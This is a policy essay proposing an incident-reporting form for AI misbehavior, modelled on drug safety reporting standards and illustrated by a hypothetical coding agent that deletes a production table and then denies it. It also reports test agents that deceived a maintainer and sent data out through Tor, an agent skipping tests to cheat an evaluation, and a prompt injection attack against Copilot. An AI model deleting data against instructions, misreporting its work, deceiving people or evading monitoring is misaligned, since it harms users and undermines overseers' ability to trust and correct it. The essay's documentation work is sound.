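E2B has four codes for the type of report: spontaneous, from a study (which covers all solicited reports), other, and not available to the sender. The code can depend on how a drug company found a complaint. If an employee comes across it on a website while looking for something else, EMA's guideline treats it as spontaneous. If the company sets out to monitor what people post about its drug, the complaints it finds are solicited. A report that someone makes after reading about a reaction in the news is still spontaneous, and regulators call it "stimulated".

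The AI form could use the codes "ordinary use", "planned testing", "other" and "unknown". The engineer's complaint would be coded "ordinary use", even if she had decided to report it only after reading about AISI's agents.

This field prevents a misleading comparison. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more misbehavior than one that tests little, so a reader who pools all the reports may conclude that the more careful developer has the worse product.

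AISI's runs were planned testing, and AISI concedes that its design choices enabled the behavior to some degree. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI did not expect them to attack real people. The label "planned testing" could lead a reader to think that AISI was trying to produce this behavior. The form should therefore also include a question for test reports about whether the testers set out to elicit the behavior. AISI would answer no. A report could still be valid if the answer were yes, as it would be for a researcher who had written a scenario to tempt a model into lying.

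It is harder to decide whether misbehavior found by searching old records should be filed as individual cases. Under E2D(R1), a company that reuses existing data for a study does not normally submit the adverse events it finds there as individual cases, presumably because ICH expects that the patients' doctors could have reported them at the time. An AI developer searching its stored conversations has less reason to assume this, because a user may never have known that the agent deleted something. But filing a case for every conversation flagged by a search program would overwhelm the receiver with false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to file a case for each episode that a person has read and judged to be misbehavior, and to publish the total number of flags separately. Publishing the total is important because a developer could avoid filing cases by not reading the flagged conversations.

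### Four doubtful reports

Suppose a system card says that "in rare cases" a model deleted files it had been told to keep. This is the equivalent of "a few patients" in a drug safety report. It shows that misbehavior occurred but does not identify an episode. Developers' accounts of real incidents can have the same problem. Anthropic's alignment assessment of several cybersecurity incidents reports "two recurring alignment issues, present at varying levels of severity across the incidents". Each incident could supply one or more cases, but the summary is not an additional case.

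The receiver should ask the developer for the episodes behind such a statement, because the developer often has records of them. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts of its incidents. If a card describes a particular run in enough detail to identify it, that run can be a case, with the card as its published reference and someone who examined the run as its reporter.

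A general finding may be urgent even if it isn't an individual case. ICH wants companies to tell regulators as soon as possible about important safety findings that do not qualify as individual cases, such as animal studies that suggest a significant risk to people. AI developers need a similar way to report such findings, or they will be tempted to invent a case from a statistic or report nothing.

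Suppose someone writes on social media that a friend's coding agent wiped the database at the friend's company. The episode may well be real, but the poster did not see it, so the report is incomplete, however many people share it. The receiver should try to reach the friend. If the friend confirms what happened and which product he was using, he becomes the reporter and the case can be valid. The original post may help show that two later reports concern the same episode.

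The engineer posts a screenshot of Fixit's denial with the shop's name cropped out. The cropping should not count against her report, since she has an obvious reason for it and can supply the missing part privately. If an anonymous account posts the same screenshot and ignores all questions, the report has no identified reporter, and the screenshot is too easy to fake to make up for that.

The decision is harder if she has changed the wording in the picture to make the denial look worse. The deletion may still have happened, so the receiver can accept a valid case about it. Rejecting every report with an altered picture at the outset would lose some true ones. The receiver can also note that the picture is unreliable and ask for the original conversation, since treating a picture as proof would invite false reports. If the whole episode turns out never to have happened, the receiver should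 cancel the case.

**An automated monitor with no human witness.** AISI's investigation began on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network commonly used to disguise where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had watched the agent at work. The evaluation team began reviewing its activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real project.

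The alert identified an episode but not a reporter. A team member who had examined the records could fill that role. Drug regulators accept something similar. A medically trained coroner can be the reporter of a reaction in a patient he saw only after death, because he examined the evidence himself and can answer questions about it. An analyst who has read an agent's logs can also answer such questions, but a manager who has only heard about the alert cannot.

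The form should record the date of the alert as well as the date of the review. Until someone reviews the alert, there is no valid case and no reporting deadline, so an organisation could delay its reports by leaving alerts unreviewed. With both dates, the receiver could at least see how long each alert had waited.

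## Identify the AI system and its configuration

A drug report must name at least one suspect product. In an AI report, the product name may not be enough to identify the model. Most people know the name of their chatbot or coding agent, but a product can keep its name while the model inside it changes, and the company that sells the product may not have trained the model.

### How E2B identifies a drug

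The one thing a sender must always give about a drug's identity is the name the reporter used for it (G.k.2.2). A reporter who does not know the brand can give the active ingredient instead. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the E2B guide also has fields for:

- a code for the exact product or, failing that, for its combination of substance, strength and dose form
- each active substance and its strength
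- the company that holds the authorisation to sell the product
- the batch number

A sender who has the code for the exact product leaves the substance and strength blank, because the code already implies them. The batch number is optional, although the agency considers it particularly important for vaccines and biologics. Biologics come from living cells or organisms, so two batches with the same name and strength can differ slightly.

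Other fields record how the patient took the drug. For 5 mg four times a day, the sender enters 5, mg, 0.25 and day, since the patient takes a dose every quarter of a day. The report also has fields for the dates of the first and last doses, the route (such as by mouth or by injection) and the indication, which is the condition the drug was meant to treat. The sender gives the indication both in the reporter's own words and as a MedDRA code. If the indication is unknown, the sender uses a code that says so.

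A case can be valid without the dose, route, indication or batch.

### The levels of an AI product

An AI product needs more levels than a drug because more of the factors that shape its behavior can change between uses. The pairings in this table are proposals, and some match less closely than others.

| Level | Nearest field in a drug report | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Name as reported | The name the user saw |
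| Company offering the product | Authorisation holder | The company that runs the app or service |
| Developer and model family | Active substance | For example, Anthropic and Claude Sonnet |
| Version or snapshot | Code for the exact product | The identifier of one fixed copy of the trained model |
| Date and time of use | Batch number | When the episode began and ended, with the time zone |
| Access route | Route of administration | An app, a third-party product, or an API (a connection through which other software uses the model) |
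| Reasoning mode and sampling settings | Dose | How much the model reasoned before answering, and how much randomness the settings allowed |
| Task | Indication | What the user asked the system to do |
| System prompt, tools, permissions and memory | None | Standing instructions, what the system could reach and change, and what it carried over from earlier conversations |

Software can fill in some of these details. For example, Anthropic has an interface that returns a model's capabilities and the "line" it belongs to. It returns the same line for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The line is therefore too broad to identify the model an investigator wants to test, but a reporting centre can use it to group related cases.

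Settings are harder to standardise because they vary between models. Anthropic lists adaptive thinking, in which a model adjusts how much it reasons, as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* stated that Opus 4.1 accepted either of two controls on randomness, temperature or top_p, but not both at once. A form with a fixed box for each setting would soon be out of date, so it is better to let a technical reporter paste in the settings as the software sent them.

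The AI system's task corresponds fairly well to a drug's indication. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting scheme for AI security incidents that records a system's intended use and, if different, its actual use at the time. A drug report makes a similar distinction when a doctor prescribes a drug off-label.

The last row has no counterpart because a tablet cannot read instructions or act outside the patient's body. For an agent, these details may explain more than the version does. Fixit could delete the orders table only because the shop had given it permission to delete production tables. The form should therefore record what the agent could do as well as what the user told it to do.

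### Why a model name is not enough

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, so a report that gives only the alias doesn't identify a fixed model. A report that gives claude-sonnet-4-6 does, because Anthropic dropped the date from its identifiers starting with the 4.6 generation and now gives every updated version a new identifier. Anthropic says people commonly mistake these dateless identifiers for aliases.

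When Anthropic released a new snapshot of an older model, it typically moved the alias within a week. The developer can be sure which snapshot the alias pointed to on a particular day that week, but an outsider who knows only the release date cannot.

The same model can also have several names. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot is anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0, while Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date. Amazon has a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, which uses Anthropic's own identifiers without the Bedrock prefix, according to AWS's *Available models*. A report that the model ran "on AWS" therefore doesn't identify the service. Anthropic has said that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. A reporting centre should therefore copy the identifier exactly and then match it to a common one, because reports about the same model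 could otherwise look like reports about different models.

Anthropic keeps a model's weights (the numbers set by training) constant for each identifier, but it can change the software that serves the model, including the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content. Anthropic says such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. If a previously stable model starts behaving differently under the same identifier, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. This is why the date of use takes the place of the batch number in the table.

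A product may also switch between models. Suppose Fixit's maker sent the database task to a large model and the engineer's later question to a cheaper one, which received only a short summary of the work. The cheaper model might then have denied touching the production database because the summary did not mention it. An investigator who believed that one model had deleted the table and then denied it would be more likely to suspect deception.

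Under E2B, if a patient receives the wrong drug, the sender lists the prescribed drug as "drug not administered" and the drug the patient received as suspect. An AI form could likewise record the model the user selected separately from the model that ran. If several models ran, the form could repeat the model fields, as E2B does for the ingredients of a combination drug.

Developers may also test a new version on some users without telling them. For drug trials, E2B has a field to mark a product as "blinded" when a case must be reported before anyone reveals which treatment the patient received. A similar field in AI reports would keep readers from assuming that the user had the standard version.

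Finally, other companies build software around the model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside products such as the code editor Cursor. Each can add its own system prompt and tools, so a fault in the surrounding software might look like a fault in the model.

### What to require and what to ask for

Longpre and colleagues, who designed an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires the model, version, access channel and location, though most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Location matters because laws differ from place to place. Developers' need for these details is a reason to consider making all four mandatory.

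Requiring the exact version would be a mistake because, as Longpre and colleagues note, users of hosted software often cannot see which version they are using. Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve experts what a scheme for reporting AI security incidents should collect. Three wanted the exact version, another three wanted details as specific as the weights, and one asked for the system prompt. Early feedback on the resulting scheme was that it was bureaucratic and asked for facts that reporters might not know. Bieringer and colleagues regard the choice of mandatory fields as an open question.

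Under this proposal, **the product name and the date and time of use are enough** to meet the suspect-product criterion. The company that runs the product can use them to look up the model and most of the configuration. The time can be approximate, and a conversation number can replace the date and time if the company can use it to find them. E2B accepts a year alone for the start of drug treatment, but a year would be of little use for an AI product that might change several times within it.

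Everything else should be desirable, and the form should direct each question to whoever is likely to know the answer:

- **The reporter** can usually give the access route and the task, as well as any model name or reasoning mode shown on the screen.
- **The organisation using the system** can describe the permissions and tools it provided.
- **The company offering the product** can identify the model, system prompt, settings and memory.
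- **The model's developer** can turn an alias into an exact version and check for changes to the serving software.

A company asked to look up the model version may no longer have the records, or may have an interest in blaming another company's model. The form should therefore record who supplied the version and when. It should also ask users for the model name shown on their screens, even when the company is likely to know better, because a mismatch would reveal either a routing decision or a mistake.

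The receiver should ask for the exact version quickly and store it with the case. Anthropic gives every model identifier its own retirement schedule, so the identifier also helps an investigator learn how long the model will remain available for testing.

### Models that nobody can look up

The proposal depends on somebody having records, so it fails for many open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. If a programmer runs such a model on her laptop, its developer has no log of the session. The date of the session does not identify the version either, because she may have downloaded the file a year earlier.

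However, she can still see the file. For a locally run model, the product name should be the file name or the name on the download page. "An open model" would not be enough, just as "an antibiotic" does not identify a drug. If she has deleted the file and remembers only the model family, the receiver should keep the case as incomplete and ask whether an old message, script or download record gives the full name.

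The most useful extra detail is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. Comparing hashes shows whether two reporters ran identical weights. The form should ask for a hash only if the reporter still has the file, and should explain how to produce one, since most people will not know.

Fine-tuning, or training a published model further on new examples, makes identification harder. A person may fine-tune a model to follow a house style and accidentally weaken its tendency to obey other instructions. The original developer cannot know what that person changed. The form should ask for the base model, whether anyone modified it, and who did so. A reporter who knows the base model but not the modifications can mark them unknown and still file a valid report. Nobody should count that report as evidence about the base model until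 someone has tested both the base and modified versions.

If a company offers the fine-tuned model as a service, it can look up the version in the usual way. The problem is therefore limited to copies of open-weight models for which only the person running the model could have kept records, and that person kept none.

A codename should be enough to identify an unreleased model, provided that its developer can connect the name to a version. E2B has a similar rule for investigational drugs, which a sender can identify by an abstract code if that is all the sender knows.

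### When nobody knows whose product it was

Medical articles sometimes describe a reaction to a substance that several companies sell, without naming the brand. EMA's edition of E2D(R1) has a rule for these cases, subject to regional and local requirements. A company can leave the case out if it can tell that the product was not its own, for example from the country, the dose form or the batch number, or because it was not selling the drug in that country. If it cannot tell, it should presume that the product was its own, report the case as appropriate, and say in the narrative that the article did not identify the brand.

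ICH presumably wants to prevent cases from going unreported because every manufacturer assumes the patient took another company's drug. The drawback is that several companies may each presume the drug was their own and report the same patient.

The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model that several companies host. Suppose an article reports that the model deleted a user's files but does not name the host. A host could rule itself out if it did not offer that model on that date. It could also search its logs for the session, whereas a drug company has no comparable record of each patient's use. A host that still could not rule itself out would presume that the episode happened on its service.

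The rule could also work for a product that offers models from several developers. If the article names the product, the company that runs it should look up which model was used. If that company has closed or lost its records, each developer whose models were available in the product at the time could apply the presumption.

The drug rule is manageable because the active substance limits the number of companies that might be responsible. It would not work for an article about "a popular chatbot". Without a named product or model, every developer would have to consider every anonymous complaint, and most would have no sensible way to search for it.

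AI developers could therefore follow the rule in a limited form, but they may be reluctant to do so voluntarily. A company that reports presumed cases will appear to have more failures than a competitor that does not. The form should have a separate entry for "presumed", and nobody should use those cases to compare companies. The rule also conflicts with privacy, because a company that deletes its logs promptly will find it harder to show that its system was not involved. It should be able to rely on other evidence, such as the article describing a feature that its product has never had.

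### The entries for Fixit

The engineer used Fixit through an extension in her code editor and left its model menu on "Auto". Fixit's maker rents the model from a developer, here called Northlake. The table shows what a reporting centre could record from what the engineer told it, and what Fixit's maker could add in its own record after checking its logs. As in E2B, UNK means unknown, NASK means not asked, and MSK means masked.

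| Field | Reporting centre's record | Fixit maker's record |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Fixit | Fixit |
| Company offering it | Fixit's maker | Fixit's maker |
| Date and time | 9 September 2026, about 11:00 to 11:20 | 9 September 2026, 10:57 to 11:17 |
| Access route | Code editor extension | Code editor extension, using Northlake's API |
| Model selected | "Auto" | "Auto" |
| Developer of the model that ran | UNK | Northlake |
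| Version of the model that ran | UNK | northlake-2-20260805 |
| Reasoning mode | UNK | High |
| Sampling settings | UNK | Northlake's defaults |
| System prompt | UNK | MSK |
| Tools and permissions | Could delete tables in both databases | Database and terminal tools |
| Memory | NASK | Switched off |
| Task | Tidy up the test database and leave production alone | The same, from the transcript |

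The reporting centre's record meets the criterion because it gives the product name, date and time. "Not applicable" would be the wrong entry for the version, because Fixit was running some version of some model, but the engineer could not see which. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of their form, and one complaint was that it lacked "unknown" options.

The maker marks the system prompt as masked because it treats the text as a trade secret. It could still give the prompt a version number, which would show whether two cases involved the same instructions. If the reporting centre asks for the prompt and the maker refuses, the closest E2B code is "asked but unknown", which suggests that the maker didn't know the prompt. An AI form should have a separate code for "asked and refused".

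## Describe what the system did and keep the evidence

Besides identifying the episode, the reporter and the system, a report needs to describe an event. In a drug report, the description can be as short as "itchy red rash", because a rash is clearly unintended. In an AI misbehavior report, "Fixit deleted a table" is not enough, because people often ask coding agents to delete tables. The report also needs to include what the engineer asked for.

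### How E2B records an event

In the European Medicines Agency's edition of the E2B guide, the sender can give each event's start and end dates, or its duration if it lasted only minutes, in addition to the reporter's words, a coded term and the event's seriousness. The sender must also give the outcome as recovered, recovering, not recovered, recovered with lasting effects, fatal or unknown. "Fatal" applies if the death was possibly related to the event, so the sender need not decide whether the event caused the death or only contributed to it.

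Two smaller E2B fields are worth copying. One marks the event that the reporter gave as the main reason for getting in touch. The other records whether a health professional has confirmed an event that a consumer reported. "False" means that no professional has confirmed the event, not that it didn't happen. An AI form could include a similar field for whether anyone has confirmed the event from records.

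Every report must also have a narrative, which EMA's edition of E2D(R1) describes as a stand-alone "medical story". Ideally it presents events in the order the patient experienced them, which may differ from the order the company heard about them. In the Fixit case, the colleague found the orders missing before anyone knew about the command, but the narrative should begin with the engineer's instruction.

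Most of this suits AI reports with small changes. The form should include times to the minute if the reporter has them, because an agent can take many actions in an hour. The outcomes could be "fully repaired", "partly repaired", "not repaired", "still happening", "nothing to repair" and "unknown".

The coded term is harder, because AI has no settled vocabulary like MedDRA. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a way for hospitals to review failures of clinical AI, modelled on the blame-free conferences where surgeons discuss cases that went badly. They suggest that reviewers start with free-form notes and build categories from whatever recurs. They also offer a first scheme, which classifies each case by what triggered it, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what the hospital should change. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in five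 illustrative cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so this is weak evidence that independent reviewers would agree. The codes on an AI form should be provisional until someone has tested a vocabulary more widely.

### Keep the account apart from the assessment

Under E2D(R1), a company should keep the reporter's own description of the event, and the staff who receive it should pass it on unfiltered. They may question the reporter closely to get a full account, but "inferences and imputations should be avoided". The company can add its own evaluation if it labels it clearly, and some regulators require one. In E2B, the sender can disagree with the reporter in its comments and record its own diagnosis in a separate field (H.3).

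If the pharmacist says "itchy red rash", the company should not change this to "allergic reaction" in her part of the record. It can put "allergic reaction" in the field for its own diagnosis.

In a report about AI, the inference people are most likely to add without noticing is probably about motive. If the engineer says that Fixit "told me it hadn't touched production", a clerk should not write that Fixit lied, because the model that answered may have had no record of the deletion. If she says "it lied to me", the clerk should keep that quote in the field for her own words and write in the narrative what Fixit told her. The rule also applies to developers, who may prefer to write "unexpected behavior" when the system deleted a table.

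### The event criterion

The proposed criterion requires a report to describe both **an action or output and the instruction, policy or evident intent it went against**. "It deleted our live orders table after I told it to leave production alone" meets this criterion. The reporter can give the instruction from memory and does not have to prove that the system broke it.

Evident intent covers things people do not think to say. The engineer never told Fixit to answer her question truthfully, but she clearly wanted a true answer.

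The second part requires a judgement that a drug report does not. Longpre and colleagues, who define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy, concede that people may dispute which behavior is acceptable. Asking the reporter to name the standard will not settle these disputes, but it will show the reader what they are about. Few people know a developer's policies, so the form should help, as Longpre and colleagues' form does by linking to the relevant policies once the reporter has chosen a product.

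**A wrong answer** is the hardest case to classify. It should count as misbehavior only if the system also broke an instruction or policy, or gave a false account of its own work. Every user wants a correct answer, so if going against the user's intent were enough, every mistake would count and receivers would be overwhelmed with reports of wrong dates and bad arithmetic. False accounts should be treated separately because people rely on what the system reports about its work to supervise it.

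In one case from Mui and colleagues, the misbehavior can be identified only from an instruction that the user may never see. A doctor asks a clinical assistant about a new patient whose records list methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, without saying how often she takes it. Her pill bottle is labelled for daily use. The assistant recommends a daily refill, although patients should normally take the drug weekly and a daily dose can kill. The doctor's question and the reply alone show only a wrong answer. But the system prompt had told the assistant to name any missing information on which its recommendation depended, and it did not, so the case meets the criterion.

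**A refusal** also frustrates the user, but a system is working as intended when it declines a request that its developer's policy forbids. If the policy allowed the request, the system has failed to help, which is a fault but not misbehavior. A refusal becomes misbehavior if the system claims to have done the work.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its developer's rules. A report of a successful jailbreak is valid even though the attacker got what he wanted, because the output went against the developer's policy. The attacker can also be the reporter. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the system will read. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite testers who planted instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot agent to reveal a user's sensitive information without the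 user's knowledge. The agent followed an instruction, but it acted against its user's intent.

**A harm with no stated cause** does not meet the criterion. Suppose the shop reports only that it uses Fixit and has lost 37 orders. Under E2D(R1), a drug company that has only an outcome, such as a death, should submit it as an individual case only if regional or local rules require it. The 2013 guide to E2B, by contrast, accepts an outcome in place of an event. Whoever receives the shop's report should keep it, mark it as incomplete, and ask what the shop thinks Fixit did.

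A reporter can describe an action they only suspect, as in "The table vanished while Fixit was working, and I think Fixit deleted it." Mui and colleagues also accept cases in which the AI system's contribution is uncertain but plausible.

### Other observations

The failures that fall short of misbehavior are still worth recording. Drug companies record "other observations" for this purpose, and three kinds carry over to AI:

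- **Lack of effect.** The system gives an ordinary wrong answer or refuses a permitted request.
- **Misuse.** A swindler uses a translation tool to write to his victims in their own language, and the tool translates correctly.
- **Error.** The engineer types "production" when she means "test", and Fixit does as she says.

If no reaction accompanied such an observation, a drug company should submit it as an individual case only if regional or other regulatory requirements call for it. Those requirements may cover lack of effect for vaccines, contraceptives and drugs for life-threatening diseases, where a failure can be as bad as a side effect. A centre for AI reports could likewise count most wrong answers and publish the totals, but accept individual cases from medicine and other fields where a wrong answer can injure someone. The methotrexate recommendation would then qualify even if the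 system prompt had not mentioned missing information.

A report can contain both an observation and an event. A successful jailbreak, for example, is misuse by the user and misbehavior by the system, so the form should record both.

### What to attach

Mui and colleagues list what a hospital should preserve: the prompt or other input, the output, the user's role, the clinical context, the model or tool version, the interface context, and any logs. Cases involving an agent need more information because an agent acts through other software. The additions in this table are proposals.

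| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and context | What the user asked, and what else the system had read | Whether the system would have behaved differently with other wording |
| Outputs | What the system told the user | What it did |
| Tool calls and the replies to them | Which commands it sent to other software and what came back | Whether a reply was accurate |
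| Logs of the affected system | Which commands ran, when, and under which account | Why the agent sent them, or who sent them if several people share the account |
| Visible reasoning | A plan or misunderstanding that the model wrote down | That the model had no other plan |
| State of the affected system before and after | What changed and how much the owner lost | Who or what changed it |

Visible reasoning, the text that some models write while working towards an answer, can reveal misbehavior. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it was cheating in an evaluation by skipping software tests. They also cite a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about such cheating can lead it to hide the behavior. So although a written plan to cheat is strong evidence, reasoning that looks innocent is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

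An investigator can find some causes only by comparing two kinds of evidence. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a coding agent may leave a fault in place because the software around the model did not pass on all the error messages. The missing messages would be in the tool's log but not in the model's context. An investigator who had only the context might conclude that the problem began later, while one who had only the log might conclude that the model had ignored a warning.

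Repairs can also destroy evidence. When the engineer's colleague restored the orders table, he overwrote the database as Fixit had left it. Copying it first would have taken a few minutes, though nobody should delay an urgent repair for a report. If an agent leaves a computer unusable, as one did in another incident that Ezell and colleagues cite, the user may be unable to read any logs on it, and the company offering the product may have the only other copy.

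Attachments should be files. E2B does not allow a sender to substitute a link, and such a rule is even more important for AI because a user can delete a shared conversation after reporting it. A sender who obtains a document late can add it to the case in an amended report.

### Whether to require the prompt

A developer has good reasons to want the prompt before accepting a report. The prompt may show that the user asked for the behavior she is reporting, or that she spent an hour provoking it. Without the prompt, nobody can repeat the request.

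Even so, **a report should be valid without the prompt, even though assessing it requires one**. Many people who see misbehavior never see the prompt. The software maintainer who received deceptive emails from an agent in AISI's tests could describe them exactly, but he did not know the agent's instructions. The engineer's colleague was in a similar position. Users also lose conversations, and some have employers who forbid sharing them. Requiring the prompt would exclude many of the worst cases, since an agent is more likely to affect outsiders when it goes far beyond its task.

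Mui and colleagues take a similar position for hospitals. Their minimum intake includes the prompt, but they say missing prompts, logs or version details should not prevent a review. Reviewers record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness in how the hospital manages the tool.

To meet the event criterion, the reporter must already state what instruction, policy or intent the system went against, which is the most important part of the prompt. But that statement is easier to invent than a transcript, so the form should show whether a prompt is attached, unavailable or withheld. Readers can then give less weight to a case without one.

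### Withholding part of the record

A transcript may contain customers' names, a company's plans and the password to its database. Before sending it, the reporter should replace each of these with a consistent label, such as "customer A", so that the conversation still makes sense. The reporter should also change the database password.

E2B's "masked" code applies to a whole field, which is too blunt for a transcript of fifty pages with two names in it. An AI form should let the sender mark the place where text is missing and state:

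- the reason, such as privacy, a trade secret, security or a legal ban
- roughly how much is missing
- who holds the original
- whether an investigator can ask to see it

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who request it. Under this distinction, a shop might send a redacted transcript to a reporting centre and keep the original for an investigator who has agreed to protect it.

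The centre should treat trade secret claims with some suspicion, because the company making the claim may also be at fault. Fixit's maker can reasonably refuse to publish its system prompt, but it should disclose any sentence that bears on the event, such as an instruction to ask before deleting anything. If it withholds those sentences too, the centre should treat the question as open and not assume that the hidden text supports the company.

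Some material is illegal even to possess. Longpre and colleagues single out child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, which image and video models can produce. A reporter who saves or uploads an example as evidence may commit an offence. Few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed offered guidance on this. In the first step of their own form, reporters state whether the report involves such material. If it does, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not let them continue through the ordinary route.

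An AI form should copy that question and put it before any box for attachments, but the case would then not be counted as misbehavior. A centre could keep a bare record of the product, the date and the authority concerned, with the evidence marked "illegal to hold", but it should take legal advice first.

A successful jailbreak may also produce text that is lawful to keep but dangerous to spread, such as instructions for making a weapon. The reporter should describe such text in general terms and offer to send it to the developer through a secure channel.

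### How serious the event was

The medical list of serious outcomes would be nearly useless for Fixit, since nobody died or went to hospital. These five levels are a proposal:

| Level | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing changed outside the episode | The database refuses Fixit's command |
| 1. Minor | Someone can undo the effect quickly and cheaply | Fixit renames a file that the user told it to leave alone |
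| 2. Significant | Lasting loss of data or money, exposure of private information, or an expensive repair | Fixit deletes the orders table and the shop loses 37 orders |
| 3. Severe | Serious injury, or the loss of an essential service | An agent takes a hospital's booking system offline, and a patient who misses urgent treatment loses her sight |
| 4. Extreme | Death, or severe harm to many people | An agent changes the dose on an infusion pump and the patient dies |

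ICH's list is a yes-or-no test about one patient's health. These levels are graded, and they also cover property, privacy, services and people who never used the system. Like ICH's list, they describe what happened. ICH counts an event as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if a more severe version might have been fatal. In an AI report, what could have happened goes in a separate field.

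Mui and colleagues put actual and potential harm in one field. In the methotrexate case, that field includes death, which would have followed only if somebody had acted on the recommendation. A reader who sorted cases by that field could not separate patients who died from patients whose doctors caught the mistake.

Ranking events by consequence alone would give low priority to some of the most informative ones. The agents in AISI's tests invented identities to deceive a maintainer, but AISI found no resulting harm. ICH handles a comparable problem by also counting "important medical events" as serious. These might endanger the patient or require treatment to prevent a worse outcome, even if they don't lead to death or hospitalization. An AI form could have a similar flag for events in which the system misled someone, evaded monitoring or carried on after a person told it to stop. A reviewer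 would read flagged cases early, whatever their consequences.

Under E2B, the reporter is expected to judge how serious the event was, and the sender does so if the reporter does not. An AI form should record both the reporter's and the sender's judgments, because a shopkeeper may consider a lost database table serious when a developer thinks it minor. Laws define serious incidents differently, so the seriousness level on the form should not determine whether a company is legally required to report.

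### The entries for the two events

The engineer's report contains two events. The first row is in her words, and the reporting centre filled in the rest after speaking to her and reading the records.

| Field | Deletion | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's words | "It deleted our live orders table" | "It told me it hadn't touched production" |
| Provisional term | Deletion against instructions | False account of its own work |
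| What it went against | Her instruction to leave the production database alone | Her evident wish for a true answer |
| Time on 9 September 2026 | 11:04 | 11:16 |
| Outcome | Partly repaired | Nothing to repair |
| Level | 2 | 0 |
| Flag | No | Yes, misled the user |
| Main reason for reporting | No | Yes |
| Confirmed from records | Yes, from the database log | Yes, from the transcript |

She attaches the transcript, with customers' names replaced, and an extract from the database log. The shop still has the previous night's backup, which shows the table before Fixit changed it. Nobody kept a copy of the database as Fixit left it. The centre has asked Fixit's maker for the tool calls and any visible reasoning.

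The narrative could read:

> On 9 September 2026 an engineer at an online shop asked Fixit, a coding agent, to tidy up a test database and told it to leave the production database alone. At 11:04 Fixit deleted the orders table from the production database. A colleague noticed that the orders were missing. At 11:16 the engineer asked Fixit whether it had touched the production database, and it replied that it had not. The colleague restored the table from the previous night's backup. The shop lost the orders that 37 customers had placed that morning.

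Fixit's maker might add that the two databases had similar names and that the agent probably confused them. That explanation belongs in the sender's comments, where readers can see who gave it.

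## Record whether the behavior recurs

Fixit's deletion and denial each happened once. Investigators will want to know whether Fixit would do the same again, partly because a fault is easier to explain and fix if they can reproduce it. Similarly, doctors investigating a suspected drug reaction look at whether it goes away when the patient stops the drug (dechallenge) and whether it comes back when the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge).

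### Dechallenge and rechallenge in E2B

E2B has no separate field for dechallenge. In the European Medicines Agency's edition of the guide, a reader infers it from the action taken with the drug (G.k.8) and the outcome of the event (E.i.7). The possible actions are drug withdrawn, dose reduced, dose increased, dose not changed, unknown and not applicable. "Not applicable" covers cases where stopping the drug could provide no information, such as when the patient had finished the course before the event began.

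When the woman stopped taking Newtab, her rash cleared (a positive dechallenge) but her dizziness continued (a negative dechallenge). The positive dechallenge is some evidence that Newtab caused the rash, although rashes also clear up on their own.

Rechallenge has its own field (G.k.9.i.4) in the drug-event matrix.

| Code | Did the patient take the drug again? | Did the reaction return? |
|---|---|---|
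| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Unknown |
| 4 | No | Not applicable |

A sender who does not know whether the patient took the drug again leaves the field out. The QuitSmoking patient, whose nightmares returned, would get code 1. A recurrence is stronger evidence than a positive dechallenge, because a coincidence would have had to happen twice. But doctors have to think carefully before deliberately risking another serious reaction, so many cases lack this evidence.

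An AI form can record dechallenge in much the same way, with "stopped using the system", "changed the model", "changed the configuration" and "no change" as the possible actions. Dechallenge is most useful for behavior that keeps happening. If a support assistant gives customers a wrong phone number every day until its owner removes one document from its memory, the document probably contributed to the error. Dechallenge is less useful after a single deletion. If the shop took away Fixit's permission to delete production tables, it might never lose another even if Fixit kept sending the command, because the database would reject it.

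### Why reruns are easier for AI, and where they are harder

The proposed counterpart of rechallenge is to rerun the episode, which is cheap by medical standards. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) puts the cost of running an agent three times on a question-answering task at roughly $0.03 to $0.15, so 20 runs would cost roughly $0.20 to $1. A coding agent that works for twenty minutes will cost more.

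Rerunning an episode harms nobody if the agent cannot reach anything real. For Fixit, that means giving it a copy of each database, no working passwords and no open internet connection like the one AISI's agents had.

The investigator may be unable to repeat the original run. The developer may have retired the model version, a web page the agent read may have changed, or a repair may have overwritten the files. Even if nothing has changed, the same agent can respond differently to the same instructions.

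### How repeatable agents are

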